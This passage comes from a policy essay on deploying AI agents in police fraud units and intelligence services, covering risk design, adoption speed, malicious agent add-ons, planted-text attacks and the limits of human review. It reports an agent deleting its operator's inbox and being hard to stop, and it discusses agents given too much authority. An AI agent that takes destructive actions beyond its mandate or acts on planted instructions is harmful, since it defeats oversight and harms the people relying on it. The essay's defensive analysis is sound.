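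Siskind and colleagues recommend that an agency identify the outcomes it can't accept and design the system so that those outcomes can't occur. They take this method from Idaho National Laboratory, which developed it to protect infrastructure. They also argue that most agent failures happen because someone gave the agent too much authority.

The fraud unit could apply this to its two worst outcomes, the agent leaking the complainant's name and the agent accusing an innocent person. It can prevent the leak by never giving the agent the name. No system design can rule out a false accusation, because any program that writes reports can write a false one, but the unit can limit the harm by forbidding officers from making an arrest based on the agent's report alone.

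### What does delay cost?

CIA director Ratcliffe (2026) argues for adopting technology faster in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*. He said that buying a new technology used to take up to 24 months, and a security assessment then took at least nine more, so the technology was often out of date when it arrived. The agency now aims to complete most purchases within six months and has made nearly 400 in half a year. He argued that adversaries are also advancing, and that the CIA should "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct".

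Old software also has security risks. If the CIA took three years to approve a model, it would now be using one that attackers can hijack far more easily than current models. But Ratcliffe gave no example of intelligence the CIA missed because it lacked an agent. He also didn't make clear whether the six months include the security assessment, and an assessment that used to take nine months can't get much shorter unless someone leaves things out or finds a better method.

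His plan to correct mistakes along the way depends on noticing them. That works for a tool that crashes or translates badly, but a service may never notice that an agent left a militia out of an assessment.

Siskind and colleagues worry more about who will attack, and argue that Russia, China and Iran have the intent and ability to exploit AI systems. Some of their evidence is only loosely related. Their main Chinese example, BRICKSTORM, was a conventional backdoor in business computer systems, so it is evidence of the attackers' patience and skill, but not of an attack on an AI model. ClawHub, a marketplace for add-ons to AI agents, is a more relevant example. A security company found that 824 of its roughly 10,700 add-ons, or nearly 8%, were malicious or unauthorised.

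Hostile states make both delay and haste riskier, because they will use AI whatever Western agencies do and are the attackers most able to exploit a badly protected agent. Siskind and colleagues say their proposals are "not a call to slow adoption", and want agencies to build the controls alongside the technology. Mahmood goes further and argues that security would speed up adoption, citing NIST's AI centre, which says that worries about agent security are already holding agencies back. Both arguments are reasonable, but standards take time to write, and an agency that deploys agents now can't rely on controls that aren't ready yet.

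The disagreement is partly about numbers that nobody has. Let *B* be the yearly benefit of using an agent, *p* the chance that an attack does serious harm during the year, and *L* the resulting loss. The agent is worth using if

*B* > *p* × *L*

To use invented figures, suppose the fraud unit's agent saves 2,000 hours of work a year, and the unit values the harm from a wrongful arrest and collapsed trial at 20,000 hours. The agent is worth using only if *p*, the chance of such a failure, is below 10% a year. Published attack rates give a rough idea of how often planted text triggers a harmful action, but very little evidence of how often it changes a conclusion. Ratcliffe and AI Now can therefore each assume a value of *p* that supports their position.

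The benefit also depends on what would happen without the agent. No detective will read 4 million documents, so the unit would otherwise use keyword searches and samples, which also miss relevant documents. A service that asks an agent to summarise twenty cables gains much less, because an analyst could read them in a morning.

### Is human review a real safeguard?

Almost everyone in this dispute wants people to stay in charge, but they disagree widely about what those people should do. Ratcliffe said that "only people can decide which path to follow". NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads accountable for how their agencies use AI, but Insurance Journal (2026) notes that it doesn't directly settle how much human involvement that use requires. The same article reports that the Pentagon's revised principles for choosing battle targets would let AI initiate an action while a person monitors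 it, whereas now a person takes the first step.

AI Now thinks human oversight is not enough, because people tire of an agent's requests. Mahmood, who wants agencies to adopt agents quickly, largely agrees. He adds that constant approval slows agents down and costs money, so he would use it only alongside technical controls. The NCSC also says in its summary of the May guidance that an agent may act faster than people can review its actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

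The joint guidance relies more heavily on human approval, but only for actions that are costly or hard to reverse. It calls for system designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval.

Stopping an agent can also be harder than it sounds. Mahmood describes how Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's AI laboratory, watched her own agent delete her inbox and had to run to her computer to stop it. No attacker was involved. An expert had that much trouble with one agent, so a police force needs a way to stop an agent that doesn't depend on the agent reading another message.

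Approving an AI agent's actions is a different job from reviewing its conclusions, but official promises to keep a "human in the loop" often don't distinguish between them. To judge an agent's report, a detective needs evidence that the agent didn't select and enough time to examine it. An agency that can't provide both should be reluctant to base serious decisions on an agent's conclusions.

On that basis, AI Now's complete ban seems too strict for some police work. The fraud unit could reasonably let an agent search the seized mail if the agent had no outside connection and a forensic accountant worked independently, using the bank's records. Using agents is harder to justify in much intelligence work. An analyst who reads that a government is preparing for war may have no independent source to check the claim against, and the minister who receives her assessment may have to act on it that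 evening.
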